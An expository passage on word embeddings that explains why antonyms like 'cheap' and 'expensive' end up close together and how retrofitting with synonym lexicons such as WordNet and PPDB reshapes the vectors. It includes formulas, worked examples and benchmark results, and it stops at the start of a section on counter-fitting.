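# Retrofitting and counter-fitting word vectors with synonym and antonym lists: what changes in the vector space and where it helps

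## Why opposites end up close together in word vectors

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs learn these vectors from large collections of text, giving similar vectors to words that occur near the same other words. This lets software for search, translation or question answering treat "car" and "automobile" as nearly equivalent. But "cheap" and "expensive" also occur in similar surroundings, so their vectors end up close together too. Retrofitting and counter-fitting adjust finished vectors using a database of word relations. Retrofitting moves each word toward the words the database lists as related to it, and counter-fitting also pushes listed opposites apart. Such adjustments are called specialisation, and the aim here is to make the vectors reflect similarity of meaning.

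### From contexts to numbers

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to linguists of the 1950s such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who noticed that synonyms like "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear around the same words. Harris thought that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their contexts differ. Opposites fit this idea poorly because they often appear in similar contexts despite their contrasting meanings.

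The simplest way to apply the distributional hypothesis is to count how often each other word in a corpus appears near the target word, say within four words on either side. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin give, "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near "cherry" 442, 8 and 2 times, near "digital" 5, 1,683 and 1,670 times, and near "information" 5, 3,982 and 3,325 times. Each set of three counts is a small word vector.

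To compare two vectors, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors, because otherwise frequent words, which have larger counts everywhere, would look similar to everything. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, which gives 0.004 for "digital" and 0.982 for "cherry".

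Now take three price words and some invented counts:

| | restaurant | hotel | bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| expensive | 70 | 40 | 5 |
| pricey | 14 | 7 | 1 |

The cosine between "expensive" and its synonym "pricey" is 0.998, and the cosine between "expensive" and its opposite "cheap" is 0.983. People mention bargains more often around "cheap" than around "expensive", but this has little effect on the vectors because the two words share so many other contexts, such as descriptions of restaurants, hotels, tickets and shoes.

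Real systems use shorter lists, typically a few hundred numbers, whose individual positions have no clear interpretation. The best-known software for producing them is word2vec, from a team at Google. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe the variant in common use, skip-gram with negative sampling. It gives every word two vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a context, and fills both with random numbers. Then it reads through the corpus. At "a tablespoon of apricot jam", the target is "apricot" and one true context word is "jam"; the program also draws a few random words, say "matrix" and "Tolstoy", as false contexts. Writing $w$ for the target vector, $c_{pos}$ for the true context and $c_{neg}$ for the false ones, it takes a small step to reduce

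$$L=-\Big[\log\sigma(c_{pos}\cdot w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-c_{neg_i}\cdot w)\Big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The step pulls $w$, the vector of "apricot", toward the vector of "jam" in proportion to $1-\sigma(c_{pos}\cdot w)$ and pushes it away from each false context in proportion to $\sigma(c_{neg}\cdot w)$. When the dot product with "jam" is 0, the pull has strength 0.5. When it is 4, the pull is only about 0.02, so "jam" barely moves "apricot" any further.

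This procedure pulls the vectors for "cheap" and "expensive" separately toward the context vectors of "restaurant", "hotel", "too" and "very". Because these contexts are the same for both words, the two vectors end up in the same region, although no step compares one target word with another. Jurafsky and Martin call this second-order co-occurrence, meaning that two words share neighbours, whether or not they ever appear next to each other.

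GloVe, the other widely used method, reaches the same place from the other side, by starting with counts over the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is about a twelfth as probable, and for "water", which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36. Ratios of this kind separate the two words where raw counts do not. GloVe therefore looks for vectors whose products reproduce the logarithms of the counts, minimising

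$$J=\sum_{i,j}f(X_{ij})\big(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is how often word $j$ occurs in the context of word $i$, the tilde marks context vectors, and the $b$ terms account for how frequent each word is overall. The weight $f$ rises with the count up to a cap, so rare and noisy pairs have little influence. If two words have nearly proportional rows of counts, the same vector fits both rows, and the training objective does not push the two words' vectors apart.

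The effect shows up in published vectors. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of a few words in GloVe. For "east" they are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". For "expensive" they are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and two of these, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", are opposite in meaning.

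### Similar words and related words

Two words are similar when they mean nearly the same thing or name the same kind of thing, like "cup" and "mug". They are related when the things they name often occur together in life or in conversation, like "coffee" and "cup". *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) illustrates both with "car", which is similar to "bike" because both have wheels and a similar purpose, but only related to "petrol". Similarity and relatedness overlap a good deal. Hill and colleagues studied word pairs from a free-association experiment, in which people write down the first word a cue brings to mind, and found that more strongly associated words generally had closer meanings. But over a tenth of the pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", scored below 0.25 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

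Better training reduces some of the confusion between similarity and association. Jurafsky and Martin report from earlier work that the words closest to "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools when the window is two words on each side, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it is five. Hill and colleagues found that replacing plain windows with grammatical dependencies (a verb's object, a noun's adjective) also improved the match with similarity, though a smaller window gave almost no benefit in skip-gram. Neither change does much to separate opposites, which share topics and fill the same grammatical slots. Mrkšić and colleagues note that even methods that can tell similarity from association generally fail to tell synonyms from antonyms.

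How dissimilar opposites are is partly a matter of convention. "Cheap" and "expensive" are both adjectives about price and apply to the same things, so one could reasonably call their difference in direction small. It is small for sorting documents by topic, since a review that uses either word discusses price. But a system that acts on what a user wants has to tell the two words apart. For example, a dialogue system that books restaurants has a dialogue state tracker, which records the user's wishes, such as "price: cheap". Users rarely stick to the system's own vocabulary, so a designer can use word vectors to collect rephrasings automatically, accepting every word within some distance of "expensive". With the GloVe neighbours above, that collection would include both "pricey" and "inexpensive", and the system would send a user who asked for an inexpensive restaurant to an expensive one.

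### Benchmarks

Researchers mostly judge word vectors by comparing them with human judgements about pairs of words. Seven test sets recur throughout this literature.

| Benchmark | Size | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives | similarity, with opposites rated low |
| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 pairs from 827 verbs | similarity, with the SimLex-999 guidelines |
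| WordSim-353 | 353 pairs | in effect relatedness |
| MEN | 3,000 pairs | relatedness |
| RG-65 | 65 noun pairs | similarity of meaning |
| TOEFL | 80 questions from a language test | choosing the synonym among four candidates |
| Syntactic analogies | 10,675 questions | word forms, as in "walking is to walked as swimming is to …" |

How a benchmark treats antonyms depends more on its instructions to raters than on its name. WordSim-353 has long been treated as a similarity benchmark, but under its instructions raters had to count antonyms as similar because they belong to the same domain. For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues showed their 500 raters pairs like "car" and "tyre" as examples of related words that are not very similar. In the resulting ratings, "smart" and "dumb" score 0.60 out of 10 and "shrink" and "grow" 0.23. In *SimVerb-3500*, Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) explicitly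 asked for low ratings on antonyms; "stay" and "leave" got 0.17, hardly more than the 0.00 for the unrelated "snooze" and "happen". Vectors that put "cheap" beside "expensive" are therefore rewarded under the WordSim-353 rules but penalized under those of SimLex-999.

RG-65 does measure similarity, but its low-rated pairs are also unrelated, so a model that captures only relatedness can still do well on it. A typical TOEFL question asks which of "sofa", "ottoman", "carpet" and "hallway" is closest to "rug", and a program answers by picking the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine with that of "rug". The analogies come from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). To solve one, a program subtracts the vector of "walking" from that of "walked", adds that of "swimming" and looks for the nearest word, which should be "swam".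 One of the nine question types covers opposites, but only those formed with a prefix, such as "ethical" and "unethical".

The usual score for the five sets of rated pairs is the Spearman correlation (ρ), which compares two rankings and ignores the scales of the underlying values. Suppose a test has four pairs from SimLex-999, and a model gives them the cosines in the third column, which are invented.

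| Pair | Human rating | Model cosine | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanish, disappear | 9.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| belief, impression | 5.95 | 0.45 | 2 | 3 |
| smart, dumb | 0.60 | 0.65 | 3 | 2 |
| hole, agreement | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |

With $d$ for the difference between the two ranks of a pair and $n$ for the number of pairs, and no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(0+1+1+0)}{4\cdot 15}=0.8$$

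If the model had put "smart" and "dumb" at the top, the squared differences would sum to 6 and ρ would fall to 0.4. ρ ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

On the full SimLex-999, the text-only models that Hill and colleagues tested scored between 0.098 and 0.414, while two human raters agreed with each other at 0.67 on average. Every neural model they compared did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the full set. These pairs include synonyms such as "vanish" and "disappear" as well as opposites such as "shrink" and "grow". This is what we would expect if the models score related words as similar, although a subset chosen for strong association is also harder in itself.

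### Lists of synonyms and antonyms

If the text does not separate opposites well enough, the information has to come from another source, usually a lexical resource, which is a database of relations between words. A constraint is a pair of words taken from this database, along with an instruction to move their vectors closer together or farther apart.

WordNet, which was built by hand, is the oldest of the common resources. It groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general and more specific ones. For example, "dog" is a synonym of "canine" and is linked to the more general "animal" and the more specific "puppy". WordNet also records antonyms, so it is the natural source of word pairs to push apart. In *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014) extracted a network of 148,730 words from WordNet, with 304,856 synonym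 links, or 934,705 links when they included more general and more specific terms.

The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) is built from translated texts. If "jailed" and "imprisoned" both correspond to the same foreign word in those texts, they probably mean the same thing. Applying this rule on a large scale produces more than 220 million English paraphrase pairs, 8 million of them between single words. The pairs vary in quality, so PPDB comes in sizes from S to XXXL. The small editions contain only the most confident pairs, while the larger ones have more coverage but also more false synonyms. PPDB 2.0 also labels the relation within each pair, and Mrkšić and colleagues treat "Equivalence" as synonymy and "Exclusion" as antonymy.

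FrameNet groups words by the type of situation they evoke. These groups can be too loose to make good synonym lists. For example, "push", "raise" and "growth" all belong to a frame about changing position on a scale. BabelNet is useful for languages other than English. According to *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017), BabelNet 3.7 connects words across 271 languages by automatically aligning WordNet with Wikipedia, so a constraint can join an English word to a Croatian one.

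### During training or afterwards

A lexicon can enter at two points. The first is while the program is still learning from text. Faruqui and colleagues describe one such scheme as a baseline for their own method: training proceeds as usual, but the quantity it tries to increase also contains a penalty

$$-\gamma\sum_{i}\sum_{j:(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}\,\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2$$

where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the vectors of two words that the lexicon links, $E$ is the set of links, $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight of a link and $\gamma$ sets how much the lexicon counts against the text. The further apart two linked words lie, the larger the penalty. Other researchers rewrote the skip-gram objective itself, or, like Schwartz and colleagues in 2015, built vectors from patterns of phrasing and counted the patterns typical of antonyms as negative evidence.

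Training on the text and the lexicon together can produce vectors that fit both. Mrkšić and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such vectors could in theory equal or beat vectors adjusted after training, but had not yet done so. Joint training is also less practical, because each method works with only one training algorithm and needs the training corpus. Google trained its released skip-gram vectors on 100 billion words of news text, which most users of those vectors do not have.

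The second option is to adjust the vectors after training, which requires only the finished vectors and a list of word pairs. The same program works on word2vec, GloVe, or vectors that somebody else has already adjusted, because it doesn't depend on how they were made. Faruqui and colleagues measured about five seconds to retrofit 100,000 words with 300 numbers each, and counter-fitting takes under two minutes on a laptop with four processors. However, the program has no access to the corpus. Information from the text now exists only in the vectors' positions, and moving a word can overwrite some of it. These methods therefore include a term that keeps words near their starting points or their old neighbours.

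## Retrofitting: moving each word toward its listed neighbours

Faruqui and colleagues published the retrofitting method in 2015. They treat the lexicon as a graph in which each word is a point and each constraint links two points. A word's neighbours are the words it is linked to, however far away their vectors lie.

### The objective and the update

The new vectors have to stay near the old ones, and linked words have to end up near each other. Faruqui and colleagues measure how far a set of vectors falls short of both aims with one number, and look for the vectors that make it small:

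$$\Psi(Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\alpha_i\lVert q_i-\hat q_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j:(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $\hat q_i$ is the original vector of word $i$, $q_i$ is its new vector, and $Q$ is the set of all new vectors. $E$ is the set of links. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared straight-line distance, so doubling a distance quadruples its penalty. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly the formula keeps word $i$ near its original vector, and $\beta_{ij}$ sets how strongly the link to word $j$ pulls the two together.

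If no word moves, the first part is zero and the second is large. If all linked words share one vector, the second part is zero and the first is large. The function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so there is a single best compromise between these extremes. To approach it, the authors take one word at a time, hold all the others still, and set the derivative with respect to that word's vector to zero. This gives the update

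$$q_i=\frac{\alpha_i\hat q_i+\sum_{j:(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}q_j}{\alpha_i+\sum_{j:(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}}$$

which is a weighted average of the word's original vector and its neighbours' current vectors.

The authors set every $\alpha_i$ to 1 and every $\beta_{ij}$ to one divided by the number of links that word $i$ has (its degree). The $\beta$ weights of a word then add up to 1, the denominator is 2, and the update becomes

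$$q_i=\tfrac12\,\hat q_i+\tfrac12\,\big(\text{mean of the neighbours' current vectors}\big)$$

The total pull on a word is therefore the same whether it has one synonym or thirty, with the synonyms sharing it. The program starts from the original vectors, goes through the listed words in turn, and repeats the sweep. Faruqui recommends ten sweeps in *Retrofitting*, the notes that accompany the released program.

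Christopher Potts of Stanford works through one update in *Distributed word representations*, using points at (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Only the first point has neighbours, which are the other two. Their mean is (0.25, 0.25), and averaging that with (0, 0) moves the first point to (0.125, 0.125). The other two points have no neighbours of their own, so they stay where they are and the first point doesn't need to move again.

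### Where repeated updates lead

In a real lexicon the links run both ways, so the neighbours move too, and a word has to respond to their new positions. The end result has a simple formula all the same. Write the vectors as a table $Q$ with one row per word, and let $P$ be the table that replaces each row by the mean of its neighbours' rows. Once the vectors have stopped changing, they satisfy

$$Q=\tfrac12\hat Q+\tfrac12PQ$$

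Putting the right-hand side in place of the $Q$ on the right gives $\tfrac12\hat Q+\tfrac14P\hat Q+\tfrac14P^2Q$, and doing this again and again gives

$$Q=\tfrac12\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Big(\frac P2\Big)^k\hat Q=\tfrac12\hat Q+\tfrac14P\hat Q+\tfrac18P^2\hat Q+\dots$$

The leftover term halves at each step and approaches zero. The weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so every new vector is a weighted average of original vectors.

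The powers of $P$ describe a random walk that follows one of the current word's links, chosen at random, at each step. Row $i$ of $P^k$ holds the probabilities of ending at each word after $k$ steps from word $i$. The original vectors of the words reached in $k$ steps share a total weight of $1/2^{k+1}$ in the retrofitted vector. A word's own original vector gets a weight of $1/2$ from $k=0$, and walks that return to the word add to it, so its weight is at least $1/2$ however many synonyms the lexicon lists.

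Ten sweeps are enough because each update uses the original vector unchanged and halves any error in the neighbours' positions. The largest error in the vocabulary therefore shrinks by at least half in every sweep, and after ten sweeps less than a thousandth of the initial error is left. In practice, Faruqui and colleagues found that by then the distances between linked words were changing by less than 0.01.

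Words missing from the lexicon have no second term in the objective, so their vectors stay where they were. Their distances to listed words can still change, because the listed words move.

Influence passes along chains of links, whether or not the words at the two ends have anything in common. Suppose a lexicon links "mean" to both "average" and "nasty". Solving the equations for these three words gives

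$$q_{\text{mean}}=\tfrac23\hat q_{\text{mean}}+\tfrac16\hat q_{\text{average}}+\tfrac16\hat q_{\text{nasty}}$$

$$q_{\text{average}}=\tfrac7{12}\hat q_{\text{average}}+\tfrac13\hat q_{\text{mean}}+\tfrac1{12}\hat q_{\text{nasty}}$$

So a twelfth of the new vector for "average" comes from "nasty", although no lexicon would list that pair. Such chains are common because each spelling has a single vector for all its senses. Potts (2020), in a teaching notebook on retrofitting with WordNet, gives the example of "crane", which has separate WordNet entries for the bird, the machine and several people of that name. The retrofitting graph merges these entries into one point.

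### Two synonyms worked through

Take two synonyms, $a$ at (1, 0) and $b$ at (0, 1), each the other's only neighbour. Their cosine is 0 and their distance is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The program updates $a$ first and then $b$:

| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| sweep 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| sweep 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.313, 0.688) |
| sweep 3 | (0.656, 0.344) | (0.328, 0.672) |
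| limit | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |

Walks with an even number of steps end where they started, so in the limit the original vector of $a$ gets ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = 2/3 of the weight in $a$'s new vector, and the original vector of $b$ gets the remaining third.

At the limit the distance between the two words is 0.47, a third of what it was. The cosine has risen from 0 to

$$\frac{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac49+\tfrac19}=\frac{4/9}{5/9}=0.8$$

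Both vectors have also become shorter, from length 1 to about 0.75, because the average of two equal-length vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either one. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this doesn't affect the word-pair benchmarks. It does affect programs that add or average vectors, because a shorter vector contributes less to the result.

In a group of $n$ words that all link to each other, as the members of a WordNet synonym set do, every difference between two members shrinks to $(n-1)/(2n-1)$ of its original size. This fraction is a third for a pair, two fifths for a group of three, and close to a half for a large group, so words in larger groups keep more of their differences. If $\alpha$ were 0, nothing would hold the words near their original vectors, and every such group would collapse into a single point.

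### The update and the exact minimum

The update above is not quite the minimum of the objective as printed. The link between $a$ and $b$ can enter the double sum twice, once when the outer sum reaches $a$ and once when it reaches $b$. If it does, the derivative with respect to $q_i$ has to include both entries:

$$\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial q_i}=2\alpha_i(q_i-\hat q_i)+2\sum_{j:(i,j)\in E}(\beta_{ij}+\beta_{ji})(q_i-q_j)$$

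The published update leaves out $\beta_{ji}$, the weight of the same link in the other direction. With both weights included, each update sets a synonym's vector to one third of its original vector plus two thirds of the other synonym's current one. The two vectors end at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), where the distance between them has fallen to a fifth of its original value and their cosine is 0.92. Minimising the printed formula with a general-purpose optimiser, counting each link in both directions, therefore adjusts the vectors more than the published update does.

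The update does have an exact objective of its own, though:

$$\sum_i \text{degree}(i)\,\lVert q_i-\hat q_i\rVert^2+\sum_{\text{links}}\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2$$

with each link counted once. Setting its derivative to zero gives half the original plus half the neighbours' mean. In this version all links pull equally hard, and a word holds to its original place more firmly the more links it has.

### Results on finished vectors

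Faruqui and colleagues tested the method on four published sets of English vectors. The GloVe vectors and Google's skip-gram vectors both have 300 numbers per word. The Global Context vectors have 50 and come from a neural network that Huang and colleagues trained on a billion words of Wikipedia, using the whole document as well as the nearby words. The Multilingual vectors have 512 and draw on 360 million words of English news; Faruqui and Dyer had aligned them with German vectors using translated text.

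"Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons" uses three main graphs as lexicons. The PPDB graph, built from the XL edition, has 102,902 words and 374,555 links. The first WordNet graph links only synonyms. The second also links words to more general and more specific ones, which gives it three times as many links as the first, and "puppy" pulls on "dog" in the same way as a synonym would.

They scored the vectors on the word-pair benchmarks, TOEFL, and one practical task, classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For that task they averaged the word vectors in each sentence, trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the averages from 6,920 sentences, and tested it on 1,821. The table gives each set's original score and the change after retrofitting. Correlations are multiplied by 100, and the TOEFL and sentiment scores are percentages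 of correct answers.

| Vectors | MEN | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | TOEFL | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GloVe** | 73.7 | 76.7 | 60.5 | 89.7 | 79.6 |
| PPDB | +1.4 | +2.9 | −1.2 | +5.1 | +1.6 |
| WordNet, synonyms | 0.0 | +2.7 | +0.5 | +5.1 | +0.7 |
| WordNet, all links | +2.2 | +7.5 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +0.5 |
| **Skip-gram** | 67.8 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 85.3 | 81.2 |
| PPDB | +5.4 | +3.5 | +4.4 | +10.7 | +0.9 |
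| WordNet, synonyms | +0.7 | +3.9 | 0.0 | +9.3 | +0.7 |
| WordNet, all links | +2.5 | +5.0 | +1.9 | +9.3 | −0.3 |
| **Global Context** | 31.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 60.8 | 67.8 |
| PPDB | +7.0 | +6.1 | +2.0 | +13.1 | +1.1 |
| WordNet, synonyms | +3.6 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| WordNet, all links | +6.7 | +10.2 | +2.3 | +4.4 | +0.2 |
| **Multilingual** | 75.8 | 75.5 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 81.0 |
| PPDB | +3.8 | +4.0 | +6.0 | +12.0 | +0.6 |
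| WordNet, synonyms | +1.2 | +0.2 | +2.2 | +6.6 | +1.4 |
| WordNet, all links | +2.9 | +8.5 | +4.3 | +6.6 | +1.4 |

Almost all the changes are gains, and the largest are on TOEFL, where the task is to pick a synonym and the lexicon is a list of synonyms. TOEFL has only 80 questions, so a ten-point gain is about eight more correct answers. The sentiment gains are small. The largest for the Multilingual vectors is 1.4 points, or about 25 of the 1,821 test sentences, and is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

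PPDB gave the largest gain more often than either WordNet graph. The exception is RG-65, where the full WordNet graph gave the largest gain for all four sets of vectors. Coverage probably explains this, since RG-65 contains only nouns and, as Potts points out, WordNet's relations are mostly between nouns. Merging PPDB with the full WordNet graph worked slightly worse on average than PPDB alone. FrameNet, whose links are much looser, lowered several scores, and most graphs also reduced accuracy on syntactic analogies.

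*Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* suggests that retrofitting helps less when the vectors are already good, and names GloVe and Multilingual as the strong sets. Its results support this only for GloVe. The average gain from retrofitting with PPDB, across the three word-pair benchmarks and TOEFL, is 2 points for GloVe but between 6 and 7 for each of the other three sets, including Multilingual.

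Srinivasan, Kamarthi and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Lexical Knowledge in Word Embeddings using Sprinkling and Retrofitting*, repeated retrofitting on GloVe vectors with nearly the same starting scores. They got larger gains than the original paper: 2.7 points on MEN, 5.6 on RG-65 and 3.0 on WordSim-353, where Faruqui and colleagues had seen a small loss. Both graphs came from PPDB, but theirs had fewer words and links, which may explain some of the difference. Retrofitting helped again, but the size of the effect for a given lexicon and set of vectors can evidently vary by a few points between runs.

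The same team tried weighting each neighbour's pull by how similar the two words are in the lexicon, instead of weighting all neighbours equally. With PPDB this changed little. MEN rose from 76.4 to 77.3 and WordSim-353 from 63.1 to 64.1, while RG-65 fell from 82.5 to 82.4. They then also linked each word directly to its neighbours' neighbours. With PPDB, scores fell on all nine of their word-pair benchmarks, including WordSim-353, which dropped to 56.2. With WordNet the effects were mixed. Plain retrofitting already lets these second neighbours influence a word's vector at a reduced weight, and the "average" and "nasty" example suggests why giving them more weight is harmful.

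### Other vector lengths and other languages

Retrofitting raised the MEN scores of skip-gram vectors at every length Faruqui and colleagues tested, from 50 to 1,000. They trained the vectors on a billion words of English and retrofitted each set with PPDB. They tested different lengths because longer vectors can hold more information and so might gain less from a lexicon.

They also tested retrofitting in German, French and Spanish. For each language they trained skip-gram vectors of length 300 on a billion words of Wikipedia and took the links from Universal WordNet, a multilingual lexicon that de Melo and Weikum had built automatically from WordNet. The Spearman correlation rose from 53.4 to 60.3 in German, from 46.7 to 60.6 in French and from 54.0 to 59.1 in Spanish. These are large gains, but each comes from a single small benchmark, with 65 translated pairs for German and French and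 30 for Spanish.

### Comparison with lexicons used during training

Faruqui and colleagues compared retrofitting with two methods they built that use a lexicon during training. Both extend a log-bilinear model, which learns vectors by predicting each word from its surroundings. They trained it on 360 million words of news, with 100 numbers per word and PPDB as the lexicon.

The "lazy" version applies the distance penalty described earlier after every 100,000 words of text. The "periodic" version trains on the text alone and runs the retrofitting update on the vectors after every 25, 50 or 100 million words. Periodic training is in effect repeated retrofitting, except that further training between updates can repair or undo the changes. The table shows the best lazy setting, two periodic settings, and ordinary retrofitting after training.

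| | MEN | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | TOEFL | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | 58.0 | 42.7 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Lazy | +0.7 | +9.5 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Periodic, every 50 million words | +3.4 | +19.5 | +4.4 | +18.6 | +1.9 |
| Periodic, every 25 million words | +0.5 | +18.1 | +2.7 | +21.3 | +0.8 |
| Retrofitting afterwards | +5.7 | +15.6 | +5.5 | +18.6 | +0.9 |

Retrofitting did best on MEN and WordSim-353, and periodic training did best on RG-65, TOEFL and sentiment. The lazy penalty was weaker than both. Neither retrofitting nor periodic training is clearly ahead, but ease of use favours retrofitting.

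They also compared retrofitting with two methods by other researchers. Yu and Dredze (2014), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings with Semantic Knowledge*, extended CBOW, the counterpart of skip-gram that predicts a word from the words around it. Their model learns to maximise

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid\text{context})+\frac CN\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{w\in R_{w_i}}\log p(w\mid w_i)$$

The first term is ordinary CBOW over a text of $T$ words. The second trains the model to predict the listed partners of each of the $N$ vocabulary words, the set $R_{w_i}$, from the word itself. $C$ sets the balance between the two terms and was about 1/12. Linked words end up close together because the model learns to predict each from the other, without any explicit penalty on distance.

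Yu and Dredze tested this by hiding some high-confidence PPDB pairs from training, then searching 10,000 candidates for each word's hidden partner. A partner ranked first scores 100, second 50, third 33, and so on. The average score rose from 49.3 for plain CBOW to 68.2 for their best model, which trains on text and pairs together and then continues on the pairs alone. More pairs helped only up to a point. On their development data, again with 10,000 candidates, the XXL edition of PPDB gave better results than both the smaller XL and the larger, noisier XXXL.

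The second method, *RC-NET* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2014), adds two penalties to skip-gram. One represents each relation as a learned vector, so that "Germany" plus the vector for "capital of" should be close to "Berlin". The other moves words of the same category closer together, but less strongly in large categories, since two names from a list of men have less in common than two names for the United Kingdom.

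Faruqui and colleagues ran Yu and Dredze's released program on the 360 million words of news. Xu and colleagues' code was not public, so Faruqui and colleagues trained their own skip-gram vectors on the same Wikipedia text, about 123 million words, and compared the retrofitted vectors' scores with the published ones.

| Vectors | MEN | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | TOEFL | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
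| **News:** CBOW | 55.2 | 44.8 | 54.7 | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| Yu and Dredze | 50.1 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| CBOW, retrofitted | 60.5 | 57.7 | 58.4 | 81.3 | 75.7 |
| **Wikipedia:** skip-gram | 76.1 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | – | – | 68.3 | – | – |
| Skip-gram, retrofitted | 65.7 | 73.9 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 74.6 |

On the news text, retrofitting did best on every measure, by a wide margin. But the joint model did worse than plain CBOW on every measure except RG-65, which is odd because Yu and Dredze had reported large improvements from it. The settings may be part of the reason. Faruqui and colleagues describe Yu and Dredze's best model as having 100 numbers per word, while Yu and Dredze report 200 in their own paper. The result shows that retrofitting beat this run of the joint model, but it is weaker evidence that retrofitting would beat the joint model at its best.

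The comparison with Xu and colleagues has even less evidence behind it. The only benchmark in the table with scores from both papers is WordSim-353, where retrofitting scored slightly lower, at 67.5 against 68.3. Faruqui and colleagues attribute the 68.3 to the full RC-NET model, but Xu and colleagues obtained it with a reduced version that has only the category penalty. That version used ten topic lists, such as food and chemistry, covering 3,174 words, and scored half a point above their skip-gram baseline.

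According to the published paper, retrofitting the Wikipedia vectors lowered their MEN score from 76.1 to 65.7, while their RG-65 and TOEFL scores improved. The paper does not discuss this drop, although every other MEN result in it, apart from the runs with FrameNet, is a gain or no change. The starting score is more suspicious than the final one. Google's skip-gram vectors, trained on almost a thousand times as much text, reach only 67.8 on MEN, and the paper's graph of skip-gram scores at different vector lengths, for vectors trained on a billion words, has a scale that stops at 74. A misprint or an error in measuring the baseline would explain this, but the paper gives no way to confirm it. If 76.1 is right, retrofitting can badly damage relatedness scores on vectors from a small corpus.

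### No term for antonyms

Every term in the retrofitting objective penalises distance, either from a word's old position or from its listed neighbours. No term pushes antonyms such as "cheap" and "expensive" apart, so any change in the distance between them is a side effect of where their synonyms are.

That side effect can be uneven, as a small example with invented vectors shows. "Cheap" is at (1, 0), "inexpensive" at (0.6, 0.8) and "expensive" at (0, 1). "Inexpensive" therefore starts out nearer to its opposite than to its synonym, as can easily happen with vectors learned from text. The lexicon links "cheap" and "inexpensive" but does not list "expensive". Retrofitting moves "cheap" to (0.87, 0.27) and "inexpensive" to (0.73, 0.53). The cosine between "inexpensive" and "expensive" drops from 0.8 to 0.59, which is an improvement. But the cosine between "cheap" and "expensive" rises from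 0 to 0.29, because the link to "inexpensive" pulls "cheap" toward "expensive".

Adding antonym pairs to the graph makes matters worse, because the method treats every link as a sign of similarity and would pull the opposites together. Potts names this assumption as the limitation that later methods set out to remove. Giving antonym links a negative weight in the same formula can push opposites too far apart. For two words that are each other's only neighbour, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=-b$, the updates settle at a distance of $1/(1-2b)$ times the original one. At $b=0.3$ the words end up two and a half times as far apart, and as $b$ approaches 0.5 the distance grows without limit. At $b=1$, the negative of the weight used in the original method, the update divides by zero. The formula also has no distance at which it stops pushing, so it would act just as strongly on opposites that were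 already far enough apart.

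## Counter-fitting: pushing antonyms apart

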